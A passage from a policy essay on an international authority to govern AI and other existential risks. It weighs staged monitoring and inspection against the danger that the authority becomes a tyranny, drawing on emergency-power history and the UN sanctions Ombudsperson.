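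He considers it unwise because restrictions can also harm people by delaying medicines and other inventions that would reduce existing dangers, and because trying to impose them worldwide might cause conflict between states. He would rely instead on constant communication, professional norms and agreements among small groups of countries, while the United States kept up with its adversaries.

Belfield replies to similar criticisms by arguing that models are trained in physical data centres, even if the finished models may be intangible. He also argues that governments need not agree on the danger beforehand, because testing each new model will produce evidence about that danger. Above all, he argues, they can proceed in stages. His proposed agency would grow out of national institutes that test models. It would first harmonise their standards, then begin remote monitoring, and only later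 try inspections. Similarly, the IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The staged approach is a good answer to the objection that the authority is impossible, but it may be too slow for AI. According to Belfield, the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. If the computation needed to train a given AI model kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 1.6 million in that time. A model that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start could then be trained on one H100 in about ten minutes. The trend will probably not last that long, but even four or five years of it would make most of the hardware limits ineffective. Belfield acknowledges that large gains in training methods would weaken his case.

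Early stages can also become permanent. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and still has no inspectors. The IAEA gained its power to look for undeclared nuclear work only after it missed Iraq's secret programme. Governments often agree to stronger measures after a scandal, and they agree faster if somebody has already drafted the text. It would therefore be useful to negotiate the authority's later powers now, with fixed triggers for adopting them. For example, states could agree to begin inspections after a certain number of serious AI incidents, or after an outbreak that investigators traced to a laboratory. This would only help if the world survived the first serious accident.

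## Keeping the authority from abusing its power

The more of these powers governments gave the authority, the more harm it could do in the wrong hands. An organisation that could enter any laboratory and overrule any state could also crush its opponents. Unlike past tyrannies, a worldwide one would have no foreign enemies and its subjects would have nowhere to flee, so it might last indefinitely. Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. If the authority cut the chance of extinction this century from 2 percent to 1 percent but created a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny, existential risk would be no lower.

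An authority with about 5,400 staff and no army, as in the cost estimate above, could not rule the world by itself. The more likely dangers are that its strongest members would use it against everyone else, or that a future dictator would inherit surveillance systems and chip controls that other people had built for good reasons.

### How a tyranny could last

Bostrom lists several ways stronger surveillance and global governance could go wrong. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellions. An intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide. Even people who had nothing to fear from the police might become more cautious and conventional if they thought everything they said was on record. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might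 never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

Bostrom calls a Panopticon that is built in advance and left switched off "turnkey totalitarianism", but he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. It might, but a frightened government might also take over the careful project and demand more.

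In a 2008 essay on the totalitarian threat, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why earlier totalitarian regimes had softened or collapsed. One reason was that leaders died and less committed successors, such as Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping, took over. Another was that people could see that life was better in freer countries. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison, and new technology might solve the succession problem, for example by extending a dictator's life. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for another thousand. His explanation suggests that a useful test of any design is whether independent countries would survive alongside the authority. He also worried that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for creating a world government.

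Turchin expects abuse to come from incompetence as well as malice. He argues that large institutions often predict badly and so tend to use too much force. An organisation can solve a problem with a phone call if it notices early, but may feel it has to send troops if it notices late. If he is right, spending on good analysts would protect people's freedom as well as their lives.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

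In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the most influential definitions of existential risk reflect the values of a small, unrepresentative group. They call this outlook "techno-utopian" because it places enormous value on a future with vast numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. They accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but think it is risky to rely on one alone.

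The founding treaty's definition of existential risk would matter a great deal. If the treaty required officials to protect "humanity's potential", they could treat a popular movement against genetic engineering as an existential threat, and others could say the same of the authority's own bans on research. A list of forbidden viruses and training runs would leave much less room for either argument.

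Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to discuss which risks are worth taking, and to approve experts' recommendations before governments act on them. Citizens' assemblies could help set the authority's rules in advance, but they would be far too slow to decide whether to close a laboratory within hours. Democratic approval is also weak protection when voters are frightened. The US Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, and which Cremer and Kemp give as an example of excessive emergency powers.

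### What happens to emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to a threat by strengthening their own power and hiding how they use it. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size of each disaster. The study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments may both use more emergency powers and handle disasters worse.

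There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of how often emergency powers outlast the emergency. The table gives some well-known cases.

| Power | Reason for it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Syria's state of emergency | a coup in 1963 | lasted until 2011 |
| Britain's "temporary" terrorism law | IRA bombings in 1974 | a permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
| American emergency over Iran | the seizure of the US embassy in 1979 | still in force 45 years later |
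| 16 Patriot Act powers with an expiry date | the attacks of September 2001 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| France's state of emergency | the Paris attacks of 2015 | ended in 2017, after parliament moved several of its powers into ordinary law |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | COVID-19 | most of the temporary powers expired after two years |

The table probably makes the record look worse than it is, because powers that lapse on time attract little attention. But it shows that expiry dates often fail to end a power. Since the 1970s, an American national emergency has ended after a year unless the president renews it. By 2024 presidents had declared about 80 under this rule, and roughly half were still in force. Most of these provide the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners, so they are less alarming than the number suggests, but they show that a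 time limit does little if the person who holds the power can renew it.

Governments also use emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the emergency. Within weeks of the Paris attacks, French officials used theirs to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN climate conference.

### The UN's list of terrorists

The UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and, more recently, Islamic State is probably the nearest thing to a worldwide authority that punishes individuals. In 1999 and 2000 the Council ordered all states to freeze the assets of Osama bin Laden and his associates. A committee of the Council's 15 members decided whose names to add. It met in private and gave the people on the list no hearing. At first they could not apply to be removed themselves and had to persuade a government to apply for them.

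The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets within days. He denied financing terrorism and went to court. In 2005 a lower EU court decided that it had almost no power to review a measure that came from the Security Council. The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It held that the EU's own law carrying out the sanctions had to respect basic rights, though it did not claim authority over the Council. It annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a proper chance to answer it, and gave the EU three months to correct this.

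The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept the freeze in place. A court struck this down too, in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that ruling, finding that the authorities had not given adequate evidence for any of their allegations. The UN had already removed him from the list in October 2012, after eleven years in which no court had convicted him of anything.

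The Kadi case left European governments unable to obey both the Security Council and their own courts. In response, the Council told the committee in June 2008, while the first judgment was pending, to publish summaries of its reasons and review every name on the list. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer to whom people on the list can apply directly.

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, usually interviews the applicant, and advises the committee whether the listing is still justified. Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing has come off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A single government can therefore no longer keep someone on the list just by refusing to discuss the case.

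Most applicants have succeeded. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2019) reported 57 successes in the first 74 completed cases. The total had reached 65 out of 88 in a report by the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021), and 71 out of 102 in one by the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). The rate has fallen over time:

| Cases completed | Number | Removed from the list |
|---|---|---|
| up to early 2019 | 74 | 77% |
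| early 2019 to late 2021 | 14 | 57% |
| late 2021 to September 2024 | 14 | 43% |

People with strong cases may have applied first, and some of the later applicants were trying again after a refusal. A removal also doesn't prove that the original listing was a mistake, because the Ombudsperson considers whether the listing is justified now, and some people have since left al-Qaeda. Even so, 70 percent of completed reviews ended in removal, so the system was clearly keeping many people on the list without good reason.

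The Ombudsperson is less independent than a court. According to the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the Ombudsperson works as a consultant, doesn't control the office's spending, and relies on informal arrangements that future UN officials could change. Governments may also refuse to help. At the time of the report, 18 states had not answered requests for information in the pending cases. The office's *For Future Petitioners* explains that applicants can't appeal, although they can apply again with new information. The post was also vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018.

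Powerful allies can still do more than a good case to get someone off the UN sanctions list. In November 2025 the Security Council removed Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former al-Qaeda commander who had become Syria's president. Three months later its sanctions committee removed the al-Nusrah Front, which he had led (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2026). Both decisions had sensible diplomatic reasons, but Kadi had to spend more than a decade in court challenging his listing.

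The reforms came about largely because the UN needed others to carry out its orders and European judges refused. National courts could restrain a worldwide authority in the same way. But a government could also use its courts to protect a dangerous laboratory, especially if it controlled the judges.

### How to limit the authority

The best protection is probably a narrow mandate. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, so it doesn't justify pursuing tax evaders or protesters. The treaty could also forbid inspectors from passing unrelated discoveries to the police. Germany barred its police from using data from motorway tolls for lorries, even to investigate serious crimes, but ministers soon asked for exceptions.

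A narrow mandate helps only if it is hard to widen. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can block an amendment to the main treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend any article by consensus, so at first the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for everyone. The other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they don't get a vote. It would be safer if the Council could adjust technical limits quickly but the members had to ratify any new purpose.

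It also helps to have different people detect a danger, decide how to respond and carry out the response. In nuclear cases, the IAEA's inspectors, its board and the Security Council divide the work this way. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China would collect much of the intelligence, make the decisions and probably carry out most of the attacks.

Technology can enforce some of this separation. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only if several independent parties give permission, and that reveal no more than each official needs to know. ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's naming system, protects its master key in a similar way. At each of its two secure sites, at least three of seven trusted volunteers from around the world have to take part before anyone can use the key. A remote switch for AI chips could require the consent of five governments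 out of nine. This would protect against one rogue government, but not against five allied ones.

Expiry dates work better if renewal gets harder each time. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless parliament extends it. A simple majority is enough for the first extension, but later ones need 60 percent, and no extension can last more than three months. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used a different law, which let a minister renew a "state of disaster" every month without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted two years. The authority's time limits would therefore have to cover all its coercive powers, whatever officials called them, including the thirty-day power in the MIRI draft.

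The owner of a closed laboratory also needs a quick, independent hearing. The Ombudsperson's procedure takes many months, and a small company could go bankrupt in that time. The authority could seal a laboratory at once and bring the case before a panel of judges within three days, leaving the seal in place until they ruled. The judges would need fixed terms and their own budget, so officials could not punish them for ruling against the authority.

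The authority would have to give public reasons for closing a laboratory, but some of its evidence would be secret. In certain security cases since 1997, Britain has used "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who can see the secret evidence and challenge it for a suspect. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the suspect, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that governments must tell detained suspects enough about the allegations for them to give their advocates useful instructions. The authority should follow the same rule with laboratories.

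Laboratories also have secrets to protect. Scher and colleagues say IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Their own draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site and requires a log of who has looked at the data. These are good rules, but the clause giving the United States and China unfiltered access to the results would undo much of their value.

Compensation for mistakes would make people more willing to cooperate and officials more careful. When American officials kill poultry to stop bird flu, the government pays farmers only for birds that were still alive, which gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early. Compensation for AI companies could be expensive. At 3 dollars an hour for each chip, wrongly closing a data centre with 100,000 H100s for a month would cost 216 million dollars, more than a sixth of the authority's estimated yearly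 budget. The authority would need a separate fund for this, or it might leave a dangerous site open because it couldn't afford the compensation if it was wrong.

The UN's record on compensation is poor. In 2010 its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN has legal immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 and planned to raise $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims, but donors gave only a small part of that. An authority that handled dangerous viruses should have to accept claims before its own independent tribunal and have the money to pay them.

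### Would uncontrolled AI be worse?

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse parts of their proposed treaty, such as tracking researchers and gathering chips into monitored sites. They argue that unrestricted AI development carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. The treaty would give societies time to work out how to govern superintelligence before anyone had it.

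This is a serious argument, but it rests on at least two assumptions. The first is that somebody could control a superintelligence, since otherwise its builders would not rule anybody. Scher and colleagues think nobody is on course to solve that problem in time, so the argument matters mainly if they are wrong. If they are right, extinction is a stronger reason for the treaty. The second assumption is that governments could not limit the company's power by simpler means, such as public ownership or antitrust law.

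The treaty would also have to prevent the concentration of power, including in Washington and Beijing. The draft lets people keep using existing AI systems, which may already be good enough to help run a police state. The treaty is meant to last indefinitely, and a country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the powers narrow, making their use more transparent and placing them under the control of several countries. This shared control would be weak at first because the Council would have only two member countries.

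Suppose that uncontrolled AI development has a 10 percent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and that the treaty has an even chance of collapsing and letting development resume. The treaty would then remove about 5 percentage points of that risk, so it would make permanent tyranny less likely only if the treaty itself had less than about a 5 percent chance of causing it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows why the treaty's safeguards matter even to people who fear AI companies much more than governments.

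### Monitoring without a central authority

Decentralised monitoring would avoid creating one powerful institution for a dictator to capture. Turchin connects the idea with the writer David Brin's "transparent society", in which everybody can watch everybody else, so ordinary people can also watch officials. Such a society might not feel much freer than a police state to someone with unpopular opinions, since neighbours can be intolerant too. Volunteers also make mistakes. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly suspected a missing student who was already dead, and his family received a lot of abuse.

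Volunteers can also find things that governments would rather hide. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images discovered more than a hundred apparent missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Publicising the discovery did not stop the construction, and Turchin too thought decentralised monitoring was weakest at enforcement.

Professional colleagues may not speak up either. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had raised the alarm publicly. A Chinese court sent him to prison a year later, but punishing someone after the release of a pandemic virus would be too late to stop it from spreading.

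Rewards and legal protection might have persuaded one of those scientists to report him. An authority that got most of its information from scientists' colleagues, whistleblowers and independent researchers could work without mass surveillance, but it would still need a legal right to enter a laboratory whose owner ignored them.
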